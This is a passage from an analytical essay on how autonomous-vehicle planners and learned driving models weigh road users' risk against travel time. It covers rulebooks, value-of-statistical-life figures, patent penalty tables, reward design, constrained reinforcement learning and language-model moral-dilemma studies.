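The close match with the human driver looks less impressive when one applies the ranking to the results. The planner did better than the human by 2.6 points on following distance (level 3), but worse by 2.9 points on staying off non-drivable surfaces (level 9) and by 1.0 point on keeping out of bike lanes (level 10). An unweighted average lets the first result offset the other two, which a ranking is supposed to prevent. The differences in avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and in the room left when passing cyclists, were too small to distinguish from chance.

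*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) keeps the strict ranking but accepts approximate answers. The method first puts the rulebook's rules in a single order that never contradicts the original preferences. The algorithm then divides the space of possible trajectories into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. It uses a limit on how quickly risk can change between neighbouring trajectories to work out the lowest risk that each box could contain. It discards boxes that can't match the best trajectory found so far and applies the next rule to the rest. When time runs out, it returns a trajectory and, for each rule, a bound on how far that trajectory might be from the best available.

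The driving test was a single highway merge between two other vehicles. Avoiding a collision ranked first, followed by not making the driver behind brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The first three rules used CVaR over simulated drivers, some of whom reacted late, weakly or not at all. The starting trajectory would have made the driver behind brake 0.28 metres per second squared harder than the limit. The algorithm removed this excess in under a millisecond.

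Much of the outcome again depended on the thresholds. The AV could make the driver behind brake at an average of 2.75 metres per second squared in the bad cases before this counted against it. The gap rule nominally required 3 seconds, but its threshold allowed a shortfall of 2 seconds, so a gap of about 1 second was acceptable in the bad cases.

The algorithm took about 50 milliseconds per plan, excluding the roughly 370 risk calculations it needed, each of which simulated a set of possible drivers. Wongpiromsarn notes that a neural network usually replaces such simulations in practice, which would save time but add the network's errors to every risk estimate. The bounds are also less certain than they appear, because they depend on knowing how quickly risk can change. In the merging test, Wongpiromsarn estimated this rate from random pairs of trajectories. Even with an added safety margin,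 the algorithm could still discard a box that contained a safer trajectory.

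## Trading safety against travel time

Like planners with thresholds, companies and governments trade safety for time. A parked AV endangers almost nobody and each kilometre of driving adds some risk, so a company that lets its AVs drive at all accepts some harm in return for travel. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that governments implicitly weigh acceptable risk against traffic flow when they set urban speed limits.

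### Reading the exchange rate off a manoeuvre

In the overtaking example, a million Close overtakes cause 3.06 units of harm and a million waits cause 0.51, a difference of 2.55. The overtakes save 20 million seconds, or about 5,560 hours. Let V be the number of hours that the planner treats as equal to one unit of harm. If nothing else matters, it overtakes only if the time saved is worth more than the added harm:

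2.55 · V < 5,560, so V < 2,180 hours

If travel time is worth 20 dollars an hour, overtaking implies that the planner's value for one unit of harm, roughly one serious injury on the Munich harm scale, is less than about 44,000 dollars.

One manoeuvre gives only an upper or a lower bound on V. If the AV waits when the delay is 20 seconds, V must be above about 2,180 hours. If it also overtakes when the delay is 60 seconds, V must lie between about 2,180 and 6,540 hours.

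This calculation assumes that the planner's risk estimates are correct. An AV may pass closely because its developers put little value on cyclists' safety, or because it underestimates how far cyclists swerve. The behavior is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the planner's estimates. A planner with thresholds has no constant exchange rate between risk and travel time, since it accepts any delay to get risk below a threshold and no delay to reduce it further.

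A fleet that trades safety against travel time at different rates in different situations wastes one or the other. Suppose its Close overtakes save 2,180 hours for each injury they cause, while slowing down at crossings adds 50,000 hours for each injury prevented. The company could make fewer of these overtakes and drive slightly faster at crossings, saving nearly 48,000 hours for each injury shifted while keeping the total number of injuries constant. This is the main economic argument for using one rate everywhere. However, the change would shift injuries from cyclists to pedestrians, which would not be visible in the total.

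### The value of a statistical life

Many governments publish the rate at which they trade money against risk to life. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2021) derives from what people would pay, given their budgets, to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death and would each pay $14.20 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $14.2 million. This is also the US Department of Transportation's current official figure for 2025 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, updated March 2026).

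FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of the value of a statistical life (VSL) in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The dollar amounts below apply those fractions to a VSL of $14.2 million.

| Injury | Fraction of VSL | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Minor (MAIS 1) | 0.003 | 43,000 |
| Moderate (MAIS 2) | 0.047 | 667,000 |
| Serious (MAIS 3) | 0.105 | 1.49 million |
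| Severe (MAIS 4) | 0.266 | 3.78 million |
| Critical (MAIS 5) | 0.593 | 8.42 million |
| Death | 1 | 14.2 million |

A planner that makes the Close overtake therefore values a serious injury at most about as highly as the US government values a minor one. The official value of a serious injury is 34 times as high, and even that is too low for this comparison, because FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work and other economic costs to it, and a unit of harm in the Munich model also covers worse injuries. If one casualty in ten died and the rest had MAIS 3 injuries, the average value would be about 2.8 million dollars.

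The official figures also imply how long the AV should wait. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis for the BUILD Discretionary Grant Program* (2026) gives the example of a level crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait an average of two minutes. It values travel time at $21.80 an hour and a death at $13.7 million, the VSL for 2024. A bridge that eliminated the deaths and the waiting would bring $9.59 million a year in safety benefits and only about $400,000 in time savings.

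At those rates, one death counts as much as 628,000 hours of travel, or about 72 years. The added harm of one Close overtake is valued at about 3.67 dollars, and the 20 seconds it saves at 12 cents. The AV should therefore wait up to about ten minutes to avoid a Close overtake. The time of people stuck behind it counts too, but the overtake becomes worthwhile only when about 30 people would otherwise lose 20 seconds each.

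Critics of the VSL object that what people will pay for safety depends on how much money they have. Residents of a poor district would pay less for the same reduction in risk. The official value has also risen from $9.1 million in 2012 as prices and incomes grew. The US Department of Transportation limits the problem by publishing a single value for everybody. A taxi company that based its values on what its own customers would pay could end up with AVs that drive more carefully in rich districts.

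A more serious problem for AVs is that the VSL measures what people would pay for their own safety, but the Close overtake mainly endangers the cyclist. Knowing what a cyclist would pay to avoid a risk does not entitle anyone else to impose it, and people often demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. So it makes sense to treat the official VSL as a minimum when one person imposes a risk on another.

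The VSL also applies only to small risks. Someone who would pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death would not agree to die for $14.2 million, so the figure can't settle a dilemma in which someone is almost certain to die.

A company that refuses to put a price on life still sets one through its vehicles' behaviour, where nobody can debate it. People who object to any such price have a stronger case against using a price alone than against a design that combines it with a limit on how much risk anyone may face.

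### Penalties in the Google and Waymo patents

Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, put explicit numbers on such trade-offs. This is the Google patent in which a truck blocks an AV's view. The AV has stopped behind the truck and could move into the left-hand lane to see the traffic light better. The patent's table lists what could go wrong:

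| Event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the AV from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
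| The AV can't make a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

Moving over from behind the truck raises the AV's chance of reading the traffic light correctly from 60 to 90 per cent. Knowing the light's colour is worth 100 points, so the expected gain is 30. The penalties for moving over total 8 if the AV plans no right turn and 58 if it does. Without a planned turn, the score is 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the example's threshold of 10, so the AV moves over. With a planned turn, the score is 30 − 58 = −28, so the AV stays behind the truck.

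In this table, 2,000 missed turns count as much as hitting one pedestrian. If a missed turn adds two minutes to a trip, hitting a pedestrian counts as much as only 67 hours of delay. The crash probabilities add up to about one crash per 2,000 lane changes, which no company could accept for a better view of a traffic light. Teller and Lombrozo state that the details are only illustrative, and these results are consistent with that.

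The method puts injuries, lost camera data and missed turns on a single scale, and the inventors suggest adding passengers' annoyance. They also suggest that a crash with an ambulance or police car could be given a higher magnitude than one with another vehicle, which would give the people inside extra protection because of their job.

Waymo received another patent with the same title in 2022. The method in this patent compares risks and gains over a range of possible movements, so the AV can decide how far to move as well as whether to move (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022). A company can patent a method without using it, so neither patent shows how Waymo's vehicles make decisions today.

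### Crash rates that reward functions accept

Developers can also set an exchange rate by accident. In reinforcement learning, software practises driving and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a reward function, a score that typically adds points for progress and deducts them for crashes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 that used this method and studied ten in detail. For nine of these, they could calculate how much danger would be acceptable under the reward function.

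The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score.

They then looked for the crash rate at which each function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Let G be the total score for a trip and p the probability that the trip succeeds. The function is indifferent when:

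G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives p / (1 − p), the number of successful trips for every crash. The crashed trip also covers half its length, so:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) · length of a trip

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre, deducts 100 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip scores 10, and one that ends in a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. Driving and staying parked score the same when there are 9.5 successful trips per crash, or one crash per 100 kilometres. Software that crashes every 110 kilometres therefore still scores higher by driving than by staying parked.

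Software could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine functions. The comparison is rough, because Knox and colleagues calculated the drunk drivers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37, an estimate of the effect of alcohol. One of the nine functions also came from a racing game, to which real safety standards do not apply.

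A small crash penalty can help software learn to drive. Early in training the software crashes often, so a large penalty may teach it to stand still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. However, most of the researchers they studied do not seem to have chosen a risk level deliberately. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the software drove satisfactorily.

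These results come from early academic research and do not show what companies used then or use now. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to reward design, and extended the criticism to the objective functions of conventional planners. The review supports the diagnosis but gives no crash rates for newer systems.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for deaths. This would make the penalties for crashes far stricter. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar to the passenger and a crash with injuries costs 331,000 dollars, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's average for trucks and buses, then the reward for travelling 331,000 kilometres cancels the penalty for one injury crash. But adding up money, like adding up risks, does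 not account for who is harmed and who benefits.

### Maximum acceptable risk

When the price of risk is fixed, a long enough delay can justify any danger. A maximum acceptable risk prevents this as long as a safer trajectory exists. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate such a limit with an AV that stays behind a group of cyclists because overtaking them would exceed it. In the invented example, the limit of 1.1 per million makes the AV wait however long it takes, whereas the official US values would allow the Close overtake after about ten minutes.

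The limit restricts how much risk the cyclist bears to save other people time, but its effect depends on whether it applies to each manoeuvre or to the total risk over a year. Suppose it applies to each manoeuvre, and AVs pass a commuting cyclist 50 times a day on 250 days a year, each time with a 1.0 per million risk of serious injury. Every pass is within the limit, yet the cyclist's chance of serious injury is about 1 in 80 a year. A regulator could instead set the limit for each pass by dividing an acceptable yearly risk by the expected number of passes. An individual AV can't calculate this limit because it doesn't know how many other vehicles have already passed the cyclist that day.

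### How safe is safe enough

Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the present level of safety with human drivers as a first indication of the right limit, but add that AVs will have to be much safer than that before most people accept them. Legal standards impose their own requirements but don't settle which comparison is right.

What counts as parity with human drivers depends on which drivers are used for the comparison. Suppose that drunk drivers do 2 per cent of all driving and have 37 times the crash risk of sober drivers. The average risk is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 37 = 1.72 times the sober risk. An AV that matched this average would have a 72 per cent higher crash risk than a sober driver, so most people who switched to it would be less safe.

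Most people also overrate their own driving. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) cites research in which nearly every driver claimed to be better than average, and concludes that people measure AVs against an idealised version of themselves. He also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when some Waymo vehicles stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. The incident made the news although nobody was hurt, whereas the deaths of roughly 115 Americans on an average day in crashes involving human drivers did not.

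This is good evidence that people judge AVs more harshly, but it does not establish how much safer they want AVs to be. News coverage is a poor measure of that, and Slotkin's article is an essay, not a survey. The stricter standard is also partly rational, because a careful driver gives up some safety by switching to an AV of average safety, and one unusual event can affect many AVs at once. During the power cut, Waymo's vehicles sent requests for confirmation faster than its remote staff could answer them.

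A second possible standard is a positive balance, meaning that AVs reduce the total number of deaths. It can be looser than parity, since an AV slightly less safe than the average driver would still save lives if it replaced only drunk drivers. It can also be stricter, because AVs that match human drivers per kilometre would increase total deaths if they led people to travel more.

*The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post, argues from the overall balance of harms and benefits that caution needs as much justification as risk. If AVs will eventually be much safer than people, every year of delay leads to more deaths. The argument depends on knowing that AVs will become that safe, and the post acknowledges that proving it takes a lot of data. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300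 million miles without a single death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

The strictest standard is that AVs must make no group worse off. To show how it differs from the other two, the table gives deaths per year in a hypothetical city of a million people, for the same amount of travel.

| | Human drivers | AVs | AVs that slow down near crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 25 | 25 |
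| Pedestrians | 30 | 36 | 29 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 63 |

In the second column, AVs do better than parity and have a positive balance, but six more pedestrians die. Rejecting the AVs would save those six, but 35 more car occupants and one more cyclist would die. That is a very large loss, particularly since most pedestrians also travel by car. The AVs lower an average resident's risk of death from 100 to 70 per million. But they raise it from at least 30 to at least 36 per million for residents who never use a car or bicycle, and these residents gain nothing in return.

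The standard also depends on how finely one divides people into groups. Among 20 small groups whose true risk stays the same, several will have more deaths in any year by chance. Even the rise from 30 to 36 could easily be chance. A regulator would therefore have to choose the groups in advance and collect several years of data.

The city also has the option in the last column, where the AVs slow down near crossings and thereby prevent seven pedestrian deaths. This option meets all three standards. At the official US values for 2024, preventing seven deaths is worth as much as saving about 4.4 million hours of travel, so slowing down is worthwhile if it adds less than 43 seconds a day to the average resident's travel time. The overall balance is the better test of whether to allow AVs at all, because giving every group a veto could lead to many more deaths. But once a city has allowed them,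 a rise in one group's deaths is a strong reason to make the AVs drive more slowly around that group.

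## Learning trade-offs from driving data and feedback

A company can decide that its AVs should slow down near crossings and write that decision into a cost function. But much of an AV's driving style now comes from machine learning, so the AV may trade one person's risk against another's time at a rate that nobody chose. It can learn such trade-offs by copying human drivers, inferring what those drivers seem to care about, or training on people's judgements of sample drives.

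### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning starts with recordings that pair what a vehicle's sensors registered with what its driver did next. Training adjusts a neural network until its trajectories come close to the drivers'. The simplest measure of closeness is the squared distance between the two:

L = ‖x_AV − x_driver‖²

This measure works badly when drivers behave differently in the same situation. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average error runs straight into it. Newer systems therefore learn the whole range of what drivers do. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model that uses a technique called flow matching to turn random noise into a trajectory in ten small steps. If 60 per cent of drivers wait behind a cyclist, 30 per cent overtake widely and 10 per cent overtake closely,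 a perfect imitator does each in the same proportion. It also reproduces whatever trade-off between risk and time those choices imply.

Human drivers break speed limits and pass cyclists too closely, and a system trained to imitate them learns to do the same. Developers can remove such drives from the data, but then they are setting the standard for acceptable driving themselves.

Driving data contain few crashes, so imitation can teach software how drivers usually stay out of trouble but little about how much worse one crash is than another. In the overtaking example, a data set with 10,000 Close overtakes has a 94 per cent chance of containing no collision with a cyclist, in which case every close pass looks like a success. Serious crashes are rarer still. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult situations and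 kept about 0.03 per cent of the logs. At one death per 100 million miles, logs of that length have only about a 6 per cent chance of containing a fatal crash.

### Inferring weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reasons behind the driving. It assumes that drivers choose the trajectory with the lowest cost, at least roughly, and looks for the weights that would make their choices optimal. Let f(τ) be the list of a trajectory's features, such as the cyclist's risk and the delay, and w the list of weights, so that the trajectory costs w·f(τ). In the strict version, the driver's own trajectory τ* must cost no more than any alternative:

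w·f(τ*) ≤ w·f(τ), for every available τ

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that setting every weight to zero always satisfies such a condition, because all trajectories then cost the same. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a version that assumes drivers choose cheaper trajectories more often, but not always:

P(τ | w) = exp(−w·f(τ)) / Σ exp(−w·f(τ′)), summed over all available τ′

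Training then finds the weights that make the observed drives most probable. Zero weights no longer fit unless drivers choose at random, but quite different weights can fit the same drives equally well. Suppose again that 60 per cent of drivers wait behind the cyclist, 30 per cent make the Wide overtake and 10 per cent make the Close overtake. Both sets of weights in this table reproduce those shares exactly.

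| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on cyclist's risk, per one in a million | 0.79 | 6.45 |
| Weight on occupants' combined risk, per one in a million | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Weight on each second of delay | 0.0091 | 0.73 |
| Delay worth accepting to lower the cyclist's risk by one in a million | 87 seconds | 9 seconds |

There are three weights to find, but the shares of drivers choosing each of the three trajectories give only two independent ratios. Recording more drivers in the same situation would not help, but recording drivers in other situations would. For example, if the delay were 40 seconds instead of 20, Set A predicts that 56 per cent of drivers would still wait, while Set B predicts that almost none would. However, some features nearly always change together. A driver who gives a cyclist more room protects both the cyclist and the car's paintwork, and it may never be possible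 to tell from the data how much each mattered.

Weights that accurately describe how people drive may still be the wrong ones for an AV to copy. A method that learns weights from driving data treats a driver's misjudgement of a risk as indifference to it. Drivers also do things they do not endorse. For example, someone who speeds when late for work may support a lower speed limit on the same street, and might be dismayed to ride in an AV that had learned from that drive.

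### Judgements of sample drives

Asking people what they think of a drive avoids some of these problems. In preference learning, raters compare two clips of driving and pick the better one. A reward model r then learns to give each clip a score that predicts the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 73 per cent of raters prefer a clip of the Wide overtake to one of the Close overtake, the reward model learns to score the Wide one about 1 point higher. The developer can then train the AV's software to maximise the score. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer instead trains the software directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

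Raters can endorse driving that few people practise, but they too see almost no crashes. A manoeuvre with a crash risk of 1 per million and one with a risk of 3 per million both end safely in nearly every clip, so raters respond to how dangerous a manoeuvre looks. They can see that an AV left a cyclist little room, but not that it was going 5 km/h too fast to stop if a child stepped out from behind a parked van. Raters are also in no hurry, so they may undervalue time, just as a late driver overvalues it.

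Waymo collects similar judgements. Xu and colleagues built a data set of 4,021 difficult 20-second driving segments, with categories such as cyclists, pedestrians, roadworks and debris. At chosen moments, expert raters score three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10. A driving model earns a high Rater Feedback Score if its trajectory is close to one the raters scored highly. Xu and colleagues prefer this to measuring the distance from the recorded path, which counts every other reasonable path as an error. They also criticise the scoring formula of NAVSIM, another benchmark, for heavily prioritising progress and comfort, although comfort should matter less than safety in an emergency. *NoRD* (2026), which describes a driving model, lists both benchmarks among its data sets. A developer who trains software to do well on either benchmark adopts the trade-offs built into its score.

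According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), nine of the ten best published methods have Rater Feedback Scores between 7.84 and 8.05. The overall score is the mean of eleven category scores, so a high score for driving around debris can offset a low score for driving around cyclists. Two models with the same overall score may therefore distribute risk quite differently.

Some developers no longer rely on human raters for training. *VL-DPO* (2026) reports using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model with no special training for the task, to help fine-tune a driving model on preferences. It then checks the results against Waymo's human scores. Any bias in how Gemini judges risk could pass into the driving model, and the check would catch it only where the human raters disagreed with Gemini.

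### Setting a limit and learning the price

In the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied, people set the penalty for a crash and often set it far too low. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on risk instead. Li and Okhrin use it to train a driving agent called EthicAR. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing an action in each situation. J(π) is the expected total reward for speed, progress and comfort, and D(π) the expected total of an ethical cost that accumulates along the way. Training solves this problem:

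maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

The developer chooses the limit η. To enforce it, the algorithm adds a penalty with a changing weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·(D(π) − η)

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) gives a typical rule for updating the multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm subtracts the limit from the measured cost and adds a small multiple of the difference to λ, which is never allowed to fall below zero. The penalty therefore grows when the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks when the cost is below it. Once training settles, λ acts as an exchange rate that no one specified directly, since the agent accepts one more unit of ethical cost only for at least λ more points of reward.

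In the overtaking example, the limit on average harm determines the price. Suppose the AV can only wait or make the Close overtake, and that overtaking would save 20 seconds in half of its encounters with cyclists and 60 seconds in the other half. Waiting causes 0.51 units of total harm per million encounters and the Close overtake causes 3.06. With a limit of 2.0, the AV can make all the overtakes that save 60 seconds and about 17 per cent of those that save 20. The price is then the time saved per unit of added harm by the overtakes that save 20 seconds, which is about 2,180 hours. With a limit of 1.5, the AV has to give up all of those overtakes and some that save 60 seconds, so the price triples to about 6,540 hours.

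λ depends on both the limit and the scenes in the training data. If the developer adds roads with long delays to the data, λ can rise even though the limit stays the same. The developer should therefore publish the final λ along with the limit.

The limit also applies to an average, so an agent could meet it by taking great care around most people and very little around a few. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier cannot enforce a constraint that has to hold in every situation. The algorithm doesn't guarantee even the average, because the multiplier only pushes an agent towards the limit during training, and not every agent meets it. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), which applies the method to highways, nevertheless claims that its agent strictly adheres to the safety limit.

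### What EthicAR learned

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR in a simulator on 1,300 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data. Its ethical cost gives equal weight to total risk, equality and the worst-off, which the Munich planner also combines, so it has the same levelling-down problem. A *selfish* version counts only the risk to the AV.

Risk was close to zero for most of the training, so the agent had little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore made it practise more often on the moments it could learn most from, in reward or ethical cost. They compared this agent, EthicAR, with agents that lacked this feature or a memory of the last few moments. Another agent had a fixed penalty for ethical cost instead of a limit, and a standard agent ignored ethical cost. Only the full EthicAR agent met the limit during training when it was set at 1.0.

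The table shows average risk scores for the AV and for other road users in 75 new scenes.

| Agent | Risk to AV | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Fixed penalty, selfish | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Fixed penalty, ethical | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| EthicAR, selfish, limit 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| EthicAR, selfish, limit 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| EthicAR, selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
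| EthicAR, ethical, limit 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical, limit 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| EthicAR, ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

As intended, the ethical agent put others at less risk as the limit became stricter. Li and Okhrin report the same trend for the selfish agent, but the risk it posed to others rose and then fell. They also conclude that considering others' risk makes the AV itself safer, which holds at the two stricter limits but not at 1.0, where the selfish agent's own risk was lower. The scores vary so much between scenes that small differences are weak evidence. At the strictest limit, for example, the ethical agent's average was 0.071, with a spread of 0.074.

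The advantage over the fixed penalty is also uncertain, because a fixed penalty's result depends on its size and Li and Okhrin report only one setting. A fairer test would compare many penalties with many limits. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* sets up such a test, with ethical weights from 0.1 to 10 and limits from 0.5 to 4 violations per episode. Even if the best fixed penalty did equally well, learning the multiplier would avoid having to search for that penalty. *CRLLK* (2025), on keeping an AV in its lane, recommends the method as a replacement for slow searches through possible weights.

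In one test scene, which resembles the overtaking example, the AV follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard agent and the two reduced versions of EthicAR tried to squeeze past, while the full agent stayed behind, even though it had no explicit rule to wait for cyclists.

The result is weaker evidence about real cyclists. Li and Okhrin used a neural network to predict where other vehicles would go, but for pedestrians and cyclists they took the true future path from the recording and added random noise. The agent never saw these paths, only people's current positions and speeds. But the risk scores used to train and test it depended on them, so training and testing both assumed forecasts centred on what people actually did. A real AV's forecasts can be wrong in ways that random noise does not reproduce, such as missing a turn. Li and Okhrin also assumed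 perfect perception. Their scores are useful only for comparing agents, because a risk of 0.071, taken literally, would mean an implausible 7 per cent chance of a serious injury.

Some penalties in the reward are fixed rather than learned. The agent loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road, and it gains 25 for reaching the destination. Apart from the ethical cost, the reward therefore penalizes leaving the road as heavily as hitting a person.

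### Driving models that use language

Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models, which add a trajectory output to a large model that already handles images and text. *Alpamayo-R1* is a detailed public account of how a company trains one. The model takes in camera images and the vehicle's recent motion. It first writes a short explanation, for example that it is slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross, and then produces a trajectory for the next few seconds.

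In the first two stages of training, the model learns by imitation, first to output recorded trajectories and then to write explanations that match them. Other AI models wrote many of the explanations in the training data. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) confirms that the part of the model that writes and the part that drives both learn to reproduce recorded examples.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same scene, and training shifts it towards those that score above the group's average. A large reasoning model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the one in the data. The answer earns another point if the trajectory matches the explanation, for instance if the AV brakes when the text mentions braking. The trajectory itself incurs this penalty:

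λ_L2·‖x_AV − x_expert‖² + λ_coll·(1 if the AV collides, otherwise 0) + λ_jerk·(jerk)

Jerk is how abruptly the acceleration changes. The formula can express little of a preference over risk, even through its three weights, which are the most obvious place for one. The collision term has the same value for a scraped bumper as for a pedestrian's death, and it is zero for every near miss. In the overtaking example, all three trajectories would almost certainly avoid a collision, so closeness to the recorded driver's trajectory would determine which scored best. If that driver passed the cyclist closely, a trajectory that left another metre of room would score worse.

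A developer could change this by selecting which drivers to imitate, replacing the yes-or-no collision term with each person's estimated risk, or limiting that risk during training, as Li and Okhrin do. It could also add a separate planner that rejects dangerous trajectories the model proposes, which has the advantage that outsiders can inspect the rule without understanding the network. Nvidia's paper covers only how one developer trains a model, not how competitors such as Waymo weigh risks in the cars they operate.

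### Language models on life and death

Because driving systems now contain language models, researchers have asked these models whose life they would save. The most recent results suggest the answers depend heavily on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 50, such as preventing a death in one of seven world regions or receiving a sum of money. Each model made these choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also without a writing task.

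The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed across the five settings, and saving lives stayed above receiving money, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 3.68 times. The rate between money and a human life nearly doubled from one setting to another. An AV that doubled the weight it gave a cyclist's safety when someone reworded its instructions would be unacceptable, although nobody has shown that driving models do this.

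This weakens an earlier result that drew wide attention. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and those below lives in Pakistan. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people, and fitted a curve to each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here U is the value that the model appears to place on N lives. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power (b₁ − b₂)/a. If a is 0.1 and the two curves differ by only 0.2, the formula equates one life in the first country with about seven in the second. A mild but consistent tendency in the answers can therefore produce a large ratio. The bias may well be real, but the size of the ratio deserves much less confidence than its direction. Trhlik and colleagues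 also give reason to doubt that a model has one fixed ratio.

Other studies use the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decided whom an AV should hit when its brakes fail. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on such dilemmas and measured how far each one's preferences were from the human average on nine factors, including age, number of lives and whether people were crossing legally. The distance fell with model size S roughly as S^−0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer to the human average, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, and reasoning made more difference in small models.

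On average, the people in the survey preferred to save the young, the fit and people of high status, so a model can move closer to their preferences by discriminating more. A smaller distance therefore does not show that larger models are more reliable for safety-critical uses, although Takemoto calls it better alignment and suggests that they are. Takemoto notes that the survey mostly reflects Western participants, and that nobody has tested whether a smaller distance leads to better judgements in practice.

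Earlier versions of these tests found that updates can reverse a model's preferences. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) measured how much each factor changed the probability of being saved, on a scale from −1 to 1. People slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers (0.1), while Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) between one version and the next. In 2024, Zhijing Jin and colleagues posed similar dilemmas to models in more than 100 languages and found that agreement with human answers varied considerably between languages. Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) found that models shared people's main preferences but tended to hold them more rigidly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025)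 reports that models also often declined to answer.

These answers are poor evidence of how a model would drive. Like trolley cases, the dilemmas leave out uncertainty, and they specify ages and social status, which an AV usually has no information about. In a model like Alpamayo-R1, a separate component trained on recorded driving, not on moral questions, produces the trajectory. Such a model could generate text saying it would always protect a cyclist and still pass one with half a metre to spare, because drivers in its training data passed that closely.

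A language model's answers to dilemmas matter more when it helps to train a driving model. In *VL-DPO*, Gemini's judgements help shape the driving model's behaviour, so a change in Gemini as large as the one between the two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash could affect that behaviour. It is unknown whether a preference expressed in a dilemma affects how a language model judges an ordinary overtake. A developer could test this by having the same model answer the dilemmas and rate pairs of overtakes that differ only in who bears the risk.

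## What surveys and experiments show about public values

The best-known surveys of how the public thinks an AV should treat the people around it describe crashes in which someone is certain to die. Other experiments describe injuries or small risks, which are closer to what a planner deals with, and participants seem less protective of themselves in some of these.

### The social dilemma

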